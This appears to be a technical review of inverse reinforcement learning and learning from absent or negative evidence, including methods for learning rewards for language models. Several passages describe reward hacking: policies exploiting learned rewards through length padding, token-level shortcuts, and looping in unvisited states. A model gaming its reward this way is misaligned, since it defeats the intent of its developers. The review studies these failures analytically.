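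Even a ratio of 9.3 isn't conclusive. If one bridge in a hundred is closed to taxis, the ten trips raise the probability that this one is closed from 1% to about 9%. Scobee and Sastry instead give every possible set of constraints the same prior probability. With no further limits, the best-fitting set would forbid everything absent from the demonstrations, which is the counterpart of Horning's ad hoc grammar. To avoid this, they add constraints one at a time, each on a single state, action or feature, and always choose the one that removes the most probability. They prove that this greedy procedure removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

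They stop adding constraints when the next one would lower the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by less than a threshold. A constraint that removes a share m of the model's probability lowers the divergence by −log(1 − m), so their usual threshold of 0.1 admits a constraint only if m is above about 9.5%. This rule does not depend on the number of demonstrations. A region with 20% of the model's probability qualifies after a single trip avoids it, when the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, but a region with 5% never qualifies, even after 1,000 trips have raised the ratio to about 2 × 10²².

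Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid, where simulated agents walk from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the method found forbidden states, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the constraints it inferred were false.

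They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so the prediction rested on observed behaviour rather than a guess about how people walk. The method found the obstacle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. This before-and-after design gives good evidence that absence can carry information, but few applications of IRL have demonstrations recorded before the constraint existed.

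### Learned, soft and shared constraints

A single violation rules out a hard constraint, however many demonstrators respect it. Soft constraints, the subject of *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints From Demonstrations*, allow occasional violations. One way to model them is to replace the prohibition with a penalty. If the model predicts that 20% of trips will cross the bridge but only one in ten does, a penalty of 0.81 points makes the prediction match the record. If no trip crosses, the best-fitting penalty is infinite, and the soft constraint becomes a hard one. Inferring a prohibition is therefore the limit of the process that kept lowering route C's reward in the likelihood view, and it needs a stopping rule for the same reason.

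*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood but learns the forbidden region with a neural network instead of choosing constraints from a list. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) use maximum causal entropy to extend the method to random outcomes, and estimate the demonstrator's tolerance for risk in the same backward pass. When outcomes are random, a path may be absent from the demonstrations because it is risky rather than forbidden. For example, someone who might slip stays a step away from the edge of a cliff. A model without slipping predicts some trips along the edge, so their absence can be mistaken for evidence of a rule against walking there. Adding slipping to the model allows the risk of falling to explain the absence.

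*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also learns the reward, and it allows demonstrators to have different preferences. On a 6-by-6 grid, ten trips came from an agent that prefers grass and ten from one that prefers rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm sorts the trips by type, fits a reward to each type, and then forbids the unvisited tile whose removal most increases the likelihood of all the trips. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that neither agent had a reason to visit. When demonstrators with different preferences all avoid a tile, that is better evidence of a rule than repeated avoidance by one of them, because personal dislike is a less likely explanation.

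On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method with a fixed reward and 0.36 for the neural network method. The separate types don't seem to explain this improvement. When the algorithm treated all demonstrators as one type, its error over 50 runs was 0.027, compared with 0.023 with two types, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Learning the reward alongside the constraints probably mattered more. Even with two types, about 13% of the tiles the algorithm marked as forbidden were allowed.

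### How bad is the missing behaviour?

A demonstrated route's frequency determines its reward relative to the others. If a route never appears, the demonstrations give only an upper limit on its probability. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes and always takes the same one. The table shows the highest probability the other route could have while still having at least a 5% chance of never appearing in the demonstrations, along with the corresponding gap in reward.

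| Trips, all on the same route | Highest probability of the other route | Smallest gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 12.7 |

Recording ten times as many trips adds only about 2.3 points to the gap. A route 20 points worse and one 50 points worse would both be missing from nearly every record of a million trips. Any learned difference between them comes from regularisation, shared features or when training stopped.

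This is a serious limitation when the missing behaviour is dangerous. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) considers industrial robots that work close to people and could injure them. It suggests that some form of imitation may be the only workable approach where nobody can define or simulate every catastrophic outcome. But absence alone can't distinguish an injury from a slightly inefficient movement, because careful workers avoid both. If a robot learns a six-point penalty for an injury and someone later adds a ten-point bonus for speed, the robot will cause the injury to earn the bonus.

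### Which step was bad?

Absence also applies to whole trajectories, and any part of a trajectory can make it unattractive. Suppose drivers at the market square can reach the hospital by the high street, or by a lane to a quarry and then the quarry road. They take the lane on only 5% of trips, so the lane and the quarry road together must be worth about three points less than the high street. The whole difference could come from either the lane or the quarry road.

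This is the free number per state again, and Cao and colleagues write out the rewards that it allows. If v(s) is the number for state s, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the policy π in a demonstrator with an entropy bonus of weight λ. The policy determines only the first term, and the other two can move the three points between the lane and the quarry road.

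This ambiguity matters only if the map changes. If the town builds a good new road from the quarry to the hospital, a reward that penalizes the lane predicts that drivers will use the lane on about 9% of trips, while one that penalizes the old quarry road predicts that they will use it on about half. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalize this point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ambiguity in a reward is harmful only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. They find that most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

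More trips by the same drivers on the same map can't show which road is bad, but trips by a driver with a different level of patience can. A driver who gives the next step half the weight of the current one avoids the lane as much as everyone else if the lane itself is bad. If the quarry road is bad, he counts only half of its three-point penalty and takes the lane 18% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions, which not every pair of discount factors or environments meets.

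Random outcomes add another ambiguity if the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 101 and −99, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. In a new environment where the action always leads to the first place, the action is worth 1 under the first pair and 101 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose outcomes change, the average learned reward can take any value. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

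### When "could not" becomes "would not"

All the ratios above assume that the model describes the demonstrator correctly. Suppose crossing the bridge is 1.39 points worse than the alternative. A driver who follows the standard model crosses on 20% of trips, while a driver who is three times as sensitive to differences in reward crosses on 1.5%. If we apply the standard model to the more sensitive driver, ten trips without a crossing seem to favour a prohibition by 9.3 to 1. With the correct model, the ratio is below 1.2 to 1.

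Wrong assumptions about what the demonstrator knows cause more serious errors. Suppose a new tunnel is so fast that the model predicts that drivers will use it on 80% of trips, but the recorded driver has never heard of it. Ten trips without the tunnel then favour a prohibition by nearly ten million to one. The better the overlooked option, the more strongly its absence suggests a prohibition, and further trips by the same driver strengthen this false conclusion.

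Scobee and Sastry deliberately treat inability and prohibition alike. A car may stay below 100 km/h because of the law and accelerate at less than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The difference doesn't matter for predicting that car. A learner with a stronger engine should obey the speed limit and ignore the acceleration limit, but we can't tell from the inferred constraints which limit comes from the law and which from the engine.

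Selecting demonstrations can also remove behaviour from the record. If an action ends in a forbidden state with probability p, and people save only the runs that avoid forbidden states, a fraction p of its uses will be missing. Scobee and Sastry correct for this by changing the model's outcome probabilities to match the selected runs. They point out that the corrected probabilities describe the record, not the real environment. A planner that used them would underestimate the action's danger.

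One response is to estimate the demonstrators' faults along with the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models each demonstrator as having a bias, which shifts the reward they act on, and a level of randomness in their choices. This can help when demonstrators differ, because one person's unusual habit stands out against the others, but it can't expose a fault they all share. If no driver knows about the tunnel, a bias against tunnels fits the trips exactly as well as a low reward for using one.

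Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume a correct model of the demonstrator, and that people are rarely perfectly optimal or random in just the way the Boltzmann model requires. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the problem of a wrong model together with partial identifiability, in which more than one reward fits the same demonstrations. The true reward remains among those that fit if the model is correct, but a wrong model can exclude it.

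### Optimising a frozen reward

The self-correcting loop lowers mistakenly high rewards during training, once the learner finds them. After training, the reward is fixed, so errors stay uncorrected when a new policy reaches places that neither the demonstrator nor the learner visited. The reward there comes only from generalisation, for example through shared features or a neural network's extrapolation to unfamiliar inputs. NCE's condition on the noise doesn't prevent these errors, because it applies only to places where demonstrations occur.

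How tightly demonstrations constrain the reward depends on the demonstrator. In the theory of Skalse and colleagues, a demonstrator who chooses at random in proportion to exponentiated reward eventually visits every reachable state, so with unlimited data the reward is completely unconstrained only in unreachable states. A perfect optimiser never visits most states, and the reward inside those states is effectively unconstrained as long as the reward for entering them is low enough to make them unattractive. Real records are finite, so even a random demonstrator leaves many reachable states unvisited.

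Suppose no driver enters an industrial estate. A learned reward might give the entrance −100 and a loop inside +10 per lap, with trips too short for the laps to offset the penalty for entering. A policy that starts at the station stays out, as the drivers did. If someone reuses the reward for a delivery van that starts inside the estate, the van will circle until its time runs out.

This kind of failure can occur even with good statistical guarantees. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that with n demonstrations and a reward linear in known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, even if the demonstrations don't cover every state. But the paper's error measure counts errors in each combination of weights according to how sharply the loss curves in that direction. When outcomes are certain, this curvature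 is the second derivative of log Z, which equals the variance of the features across the model's own trips.

A feature present in half of the model's trips has a variance of 0.25, so 100 demonstrations determine its weight to within about 0.2 points. For a feature present in 1% of trips, the margin is about 1 point. If no trip under the model has the feature, the variance is zero, and the guarantee does not limit the error in its weight. The guarantee is therefore useful for reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour, but much less useful for optimising the reward in a new setting.

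### What labelled failures add

A trip over the bridge that someone has marked as a failure is direct evidence of a prohibition. Suppose the model gives the bridge a probability of 1%, so ten trips without a crossing favour a prohibition by only 1.1 to 1. If a judge who is right 95% of the time watches one crossing and calls it unacceptable, the ratio is 19 to 1. This second ratio depends on the judge's accuracy, not on the probability the model gave the bridge. A recorded failure also shows that the behaviour was possible, which removes the confusion between "could not" and "would not". The learner's own samples show what the learner can do, but nobody has labelled them as acceptable or unacceptable.

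*Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (2016) adds labelled failures to maximum causal entropy IRL. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the learner must still match the average features of the successful demonstrations, and an extra term favours policies whose features differ from those of the failures. Training concentrates on the successes first and on the failures later. The method keeps the partition function, so the labelled failures supplement the implicit negative evidence.

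The matching requirement is needed because failures resemble successes in most respects. A robot that breaks a plate has usually picked it up correctly and carried it to the rack, so moving away from everything in that attempt would also discourage the good parts. In simulation and on data from a real robot, the method learned faster than maximum causal entropy IRL and generalised better, especially with few successful demonstrations, which is also when absence is weakest as evidence. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) notes that the method needs a label for each demonstration and a reward linear in known features. It also describes an earlier approach that also required people to sort the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short.

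People can also produce failures on purpose, which is sometimes easier than succeeding. *Ergodic imitation* (2021) combines demonstrations of what not to do with successful ones, which helped particularly on tasks with several good solutions. A teacher can choose failures that the learner would be unlikely to reach by itself. But teachers can't injure people to provide examples, and injuries are where the missing evidence matters most.

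Recorded failures can even replace demonstrations as the fixed side of the contrast. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) train a discriminator to measure how much the learner's behaviour differs from past failures, and use the result as a reward. This performed competitively with existing methods on tasks where the ordinary reward is rare. Behaviour can differ from known failures without succeeding, so the rare reward still has to define the task.

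Comparisons between parts of trajectories can show which step was wrong, which a label on a whole trajectory can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible step, if the judge's errors follow the Boltzmann model. In the quarry example, a judge could compare the lane alone with the quarry road alone. Comparisons between complete trips from the usual starting point leave much of the original ambiguity, because both roads always appear together.

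### Failures that the reward model finds itself

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use "failure" in another sense in *Learning from Failures*. They try to recover the reward that a language model learned when developers trained it to be less toxic. Each of their 20,000 training pairs contains one response from the original model and one from the detoxified model to the same prompt, and the reward should rank the detoxified model's response higher. A failure is a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and their method gives these pairs extra weight.

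They select the failures either by checking the reward's sign against toxicity labels or by looking only for small or negative differences in reward within a pair. The table shows results for the maximum-entropy versions. The F1 score measures how well the reward classifies responses, and the last column measures its distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale.

| How the method selects failures | F1 score (higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
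|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| The reward model's own margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

With labels, the learned reward moved closer to the true one, and its classification barely changed. The version without labels classified better but moved further from the true reward, which contradicts Patel and colleagues' claim that it recovers the reward most faithfully. This is likely because some original responses were already harmless, and putting more weight on those pairs forces the reward to score two responses differently when they don't differ in toxicity.

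They also prove that the extra constraints reduce ambiguity by shrinking the set of rewards that fit, but this brings the recovered reward closer to the true one only if the constraints are correct. In a practical test, they trained a small language model on the recovered rewards. About 6% of its responses were toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with the standard one and 4% with the true reward. The test is a useful check on a frozen reward, but it covers only toxicity.

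### Demonstrators known to be imperfect

Information about quality can also apply to a whole demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that we know an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. They keep every reward under which each demonstrator stays within that limit:

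(best achievable reward) − (demonstrator k's reward) ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator k.

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. Unlike a likelihood, the condition doesn't require the demonstrator to use good options often. A driver who overlooks the tunnel can still be within his limit, so his trips don't have to count against the tunnel. If another driver uses the tunnel, the method excludes any reward that makes this a serious enough mistake to put him over his limit.

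Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent elsewhere on the map. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the other 19. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a MaxEnt method. Any given portal is ignored by 19 of the 20 demonstrators, and this counts as evidence against the portal when a likelihood is fitted to their pooled behaviour. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the MaxEnt shortfall fell further, from 0.594 to 0.330, while the new method's reached 0.002.

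A language model experiment had the same structure. Five demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools, and each used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the other four. The MaxEnt reward gave the optimal answer a higher score than a nearly optimal one only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. With the limits on suboptimality, the figure was 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with five.

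These experiments were designed around demonstrators with gaps in their knowledge, so they show how badly pooled imitation can fail rather than how often it does. The method also needs the limits as input. If nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them as settings, which gives up much of the method's advantage.

Even correct limits don't exclude a flat reward. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues maximise the gap in reward between the demonstrators and a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning. The method therefore still needs a contrast set, but one that someone has judged to be worse. If no natural baseline exists, they suggest a policy that acts uniformly at random. This policy is almost certainly worse than the demonstrators, but it differs from them in so many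 ways that a large gap may not reflect what makes their behaviour good.

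## Whether the contrast teaches the task or only surface differences

A language model's answers are more often wrong than reference answers, and they may also be longer, more cautious or laid out differently. A discriminator can use any of these differences to tell the two apart, and the model then earns its reward by removing whichever difference the discriminator used. In robotics, discriminators often picked up irrelevant details of the recordings. The problem is easier to study in language models because, on some tasks, a program can check every answer, so researchers can test whether a learned reward followed correctness.

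### Fine-tuning has its own negatives

The usual way to train a language model on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in the reference answer given the tokens before it. This seems to use only good examples. But the model gives every token a in its vocabulary a score z(s, a), where s is the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z(s, a)) / Σ exp(z(s, a′)), summed over all tokens a′.

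The denominator is a partition function for a single token, and the vocabulary is small enough to sum over exactly, so fine-tuning doesn't need samples to estimate it. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the reference continues with "Canberra". If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.5, Sydney 0.4 and all other tokens 0.1 in total, the gradient is +0.5 for Canberra's score, −0.4 for Sydney's and −0.1 shared among the rest. Sydney gets most of the negative evidence, although nobody marked it as wrong.

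A 2025 argument goes further and treats fine-tuning as a form of IRL. In the backward pass of MaxEnt IRL, the score of an action is its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. If we read the model's scores this way, the reward for each token is

r(s, a) = z(s, a) − log Σ exp(z(s′, a′)),

where s′ is the text after adding token a. The fine-tuned model is then exactly the policy that MaxEnt IRL predicts for this reward, and because it fits whole answers by maximum likelihood, label bias does not arise. But if we add up the reward over a whole answer, nearly everything cancels, leaving the answer's log probability plus a constant for the prompt. Such a reward always ranks answers to the same prompt by how likely the model is to write them, so it adds nothing to the model it came from.

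A contrast between whole answers can add something in two situations. Fine-tuning is a form of behavioural cloning, so it gives no evidence about how the model continues from its own mistakes. It also can't train reasoning that the demonstrations leave out. Many collections of reference answers pair a question q with an answer a, without the thinking behind it. A reasoning model writes a trace z first, so its probability of giving the answer is

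π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q), summed over all possible traces z,

and there are far too many traces to sum over. A reward for finished answers avoids this sum. The model writes a trace and an answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens the traces that led to high-scoring answers.

### Self-play

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, applied maximum-likelihood IRL to fine-tuning before reasoning models were common. They penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is

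π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The reward gradient is again the average over demonstrations minus the average over the model's own answers.

The paper illustrates the difference between IRL and fine-tuning with three answers that are equally likely under the reference model and a single demonstration of the third. Fine-tuning moves all the probability to the third answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, and R is twice β, IRL gives the third answer about 79% and the other two about 11% each. The paper's table gives the other two twice the correct share, so its probabilities add up to more than one. However, the other two keep some probability because the reward is limited. Without that limit, their rewards would fall forever, like route C's.

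One of their two algorithms trains a separate reward model. The other rearranges the formula above into

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The language model can then act as its own reward model, and training raises the log-ratio of the demonstration relative to that of an answer from an earlier version of the model. Li and colleagues point out that this is closely related to self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a 2024 method that uses the same comparison but was derived from a different starting point.

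If each round starts from a frozen copy of the model and uses a logistic loss, the first gradient step is self-contrastive estimation with a normalised model. The term for the model's own answers averages to zero, so on average the comparison adds nothing and the step is ordinary fine-tuning. Later steps differ because pairs that the model already separates count for less.

Li and colleagues found modest gains when they trained models only on the preferred responses from a dataset of human comparisons. On test pairs, their methods gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, while fine-tuning gave it a lower probability. In one case, the average score on a public leaderboard rose from 59.47% to 61.03%.

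### A critic that compares two answers

A larger gain seems to need a scorer that can do something the policy's own probabilities can't, such as checking an answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) builds such a scorer for reasoning models. Its method, RARO, starts from the same formula, with a partition function Z(q) for each question, so its reward gradient is also the average over the expert answers minus the average over the policy's own answers. The second average comes from log Z(q).

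The reward comes from a critic, a language model that reasons about an answer and then labels it "expert" or "policy". If r is the probability of the label "expert", following this gradient amounts to giving the critic a point for each correct label and the policy a point whenever the critic labels its answer "expert".

This version became unstable as the policy improved. The critic received one answer at a time, with nothing to compare it to. Once the policy's answers were about as good as the expert's, the critic could do no better than chance, so the policy's reward was mostly noise.

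The remedy was to show the critic the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question and have it pick the expert's or declare a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic scores 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to choose only when it is more than 55% likely to be right. The policy scores 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0 if the critic picks the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie. After about 150 training steps, around 70% of the verdicts were ties. Because every tie gives the policy the same score whatever it wrote, the policy learns only from questions where the critic can tell the two answers apart.

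A single language model serves as both policy and critic. Half of the critic's examples come from a store of the policy's earlier answers, because otherwise the policy cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer caught. Cai and colleagues tested the method's components on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 38.6% without ties, 36.9% with the single-answer critic, 35.9% if the critic gave its verdict without reasoning, and 35.4% without the store of old answers. Removing either the critic's reasoning or the store therefore left the method about level with fine-tuning, which reached 35.7%. The evidence for ties is weaker, since removing them lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

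The next table gives the main results. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The poetry figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 chose the model's poem over a published one.

| Task and model size | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
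| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO closed about 80% of the gap between fine-tuning and training with a verifier (a program that checks the final answer) on Countdown, but only 37% to 64% on DeepMath. We would expect this difference if the critic works by checking answers, because evaluating a Countdown expression takes only a few steps, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. If the critic relied on style, we would have no reason to expect it to do better on Countdown.

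The Countdown model also learned to search, trying combinations and dropping those that came out too high or too low. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while accuracy with fine-tuning stayed at 40.7%. The reference answers contained no searching, so the model must have learned to search from the reward.

The trained critic can also pick the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament, which raised the 3B model's score on DeepMath to 57.9%. The verifier-trained model still scored higher with the same procedure, at 67.5%. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated during training, although quality improved overall.

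### A separate and larger judge

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, kept the single-answer comparison but changed the judge. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), uses a separate model as the judge, which can be much larger than the generator. The judge is given the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, and outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The generator's reward is the probability the judge assigns to A, so it is graded rather than all-or-nothing. To keep the judge from becoming too strong for the generator, training skips most of the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 75% in most of the experiments.

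Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with verifiers, which RAL itself used only for evaluation. The first is multiplying two four-digit numbers. The second is Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small program and gets 20 points out of 100 if the program is readable but fails. The third is working out a molecule's formula from a string that describes its structure.

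| Method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Verifier | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Verifier combined with a judge | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the generator | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, largest judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

With its largest judges, RAL matched the verifier within the margin of error on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. Both the judge's size and the length of training mattered. On Countdown-Code, the smaller judges levelled off or got worse, a judge with 14 billion parameters came close to the verifier, and one with 32 billion overtook it after 4,000 steps. The generator had only 1.7 billion parameters. On multiplication, the larger judges needed 3,000 steps to catch up with the verifier. RAL also trained for longer than the verifier runs, so the table shows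 the performance RAL can reach but not how efficiently it trains.

Correct answers among the generator's samples are false negatives, but they do no harm in multiplication, provided the judge can tell right from wrong. Each problem has one right answer, so a correct sample is identical to the reference and the earlier calculation for an ideal discriminator applies. If the generator is right half the time, a correct answer scores 0.67 and a wrong one 0. The generator writes eight answers per question, and training subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. After this rescaling, scores of 0.67 and 0 have the same effect as a verifier's 1 and 0.

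The judges probably couldn't do that perfectly. They had to respond with a single token, without reasoning first. When a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters multiplied without reasoning, it got only 0.5% of the products right. Yet a generator trained with a judge of that size reached 86%. The judge may have relied on partial checks, such as the last digit or the rough size of the number. Judges, especially larger ones, did give lower scores to answers with larger relative errors. Each partial check is a surface cue, but the easiest way for a generator that can reason to pass all of them is to multiply correctly.

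RAL beat the verifier on molecular formulas partly because the verifier marks answers only as right or wrong. A group of eight wrong answers therefore gives the generator no training signal, whereas a judge can still score some of them higher than others. This advantage was larger because the generator was often wrong early in training. Fine-tuning on the same reference answers reached 94.5%, far above RAL's 81.6%, so when a model can produce the answer directly, copying the references may work better than learning a reward from them. On multiplication, RAL reached 94.9% and the fine-tuned model 0.5%, but much of that gap reflects the value of reasoning, because the RAL model could reason first while the fine-tuned model had to answer at once.

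### What the instructions supply

Both methods also gave their judges some information about the task. In RARO, the critic for mathematics has instructions to decide which of two answers is correct. In RAL, the multiplication judge's instructions describe the reference as the exact product, and those for Countdown-Code list the rules for a valid solution. A pretrained language model can already apply such instructions to some extent. The contrast can then improve how well it applies a standard it was given, which is easier than discovering the standard from examples.

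The molecular formula task is a cleaner test. The judge saw the question and a candidate answer, and was asked only whether the candidate was a reference or generated. RAL still improved accuracy, so explicit rules are not essential. However, formulas and products leave almost no room for style, so these tasks show that a judge can learn correctness when there is little else to learn.

Correct solutions can vary more in Countdown-Code, because many expressions reach the same target. The judge's accuracy stayed above chance throughout, and Bou and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it detected differences between the generator's correct solutions and the references, which another language model had written. Its scores still fell as the size of the error grew, so the reward reflected both errors and these harmless differences, without the harmless differences dominating.

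### Sorting the answers first

A reasoning trace gives a discriminator far more text to recognise than a final answer does. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include traces, and argues that labelling all the expert's traces positive and all the model's negative would teach a critic about style instead of reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, builds the positive and negative classes differently.

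| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| Written by the expert | Positive |
| Written by the model, with the expert's final answer | Positive |
| Written by the model, with a different final answer | Negative |
| Written by the expert, with errors inserted | Negative |

Both classes now contain writing by the model and the expert, so authorship no longer reveals the label. This addresses the problem more directly than PU learning, which does not identify the successes.

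R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of base model and dataset, taking the best version in each. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the three base models scored 85.8%, 80.6% and 90.4% with R-AIRL, compared with 70.1%, 66.6% and 76.6% with fine-tuning. On the medical and general science questions, R-AIRL's scores ranged from 3.9 points below fine-tuning to 2.5 points above it, and many of these differences were within the margin of error.

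Fanconi and colleagues compare final answers with the expert's, which is how a verifier checks school arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, although they describe their method as working without a verifier. Their results therefore show how useful a critic can be once the successes have been separated from the failures, but don't show that demonstrations alone are enough. Answers also can't be sorted this way where good ones vary, as in poetry.

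The learned reward captured something about reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single mistake into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best critic, the sharpest drop came within one token of the mistake 65.8% of the time, about 54 percentage points above chance. The critics had also trained on corrupted traces, so they may partly have been recognizing a familiar kind of corruption.

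Rewarding each token was much less reliable than rewarding the whole trace. With token-level rewards, one model scored 38.4% on GSM8K, far below fine-tuning. In some of these runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, a sign that the policy had found a shortcut.

### Length and style

If the demonstrations differ from the contrast set in style, an accurate reward will include style. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) show this in *IR³* with models trained on human feedback. Their method is an example of the classification view. It recovers the reward behind such training by having a network pick out the trained model's response from among several written by the baseline model it started from. All the candidates answer the same prompt x, so they share Z(x), which cancels and leaves a softmax over rewards that is easy to compute.

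Beigi and colleagues tested this on five known reward models, and the recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. In a separate test, they broke down the reward of a model that had learned to favour long responses and found 22 features behind the problem, covering needless elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The recovery was accurate, because the trained model did pad its answers. But the contrast shows only what changed in training, not which changes were improvements, so the researchers needed roughly 100 to 500 responses already marked as exploiting the reward to separate these features from the useful ones.

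*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* takes the opposite approach and names the permitted features in advance. One of the eight is length, so the researchers could watch a shortcut develop. They fine-tuned a model on 4,000 demonstrations, fitted the discriminator once, and then froze it and trained the model against it. The discriminator had learned to associate greater length with the demonstrations, and average responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked a demonstration above one of the model's responses only about 8% of the time.

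The remedy was to refit the discriminator on fresh responses, and with refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens. Once the model writes more than the demonstrators, a longer response is more likely to be the model's, so length no longer earns reward. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before any fine-tuning.

| Features available to the discriminator | Frozen | Refitted |
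|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting made a large difference only when length was available as a shortcut. Leaving length out worked nearly as well, but someone first had to suspect that length was a problem. Here the self-correcting loop acts on style, but it corrects only what the model overdoes. If the demonstrations are long, the model has to write long responses to match them, whether or not length helps the reader.

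The same paper shows that a discriminator can be good at identifying the author but mediocre at judging quality. Its discriminators ranked a demonstration above another model's response 83% of the time for adult readers and 91% for children. But when they chose the best of 16 responses by that model, their choice beat a random alternative in only 54% and 63% of the decided comparisons. The 16 responses were often similar, which may explain part of the drop.

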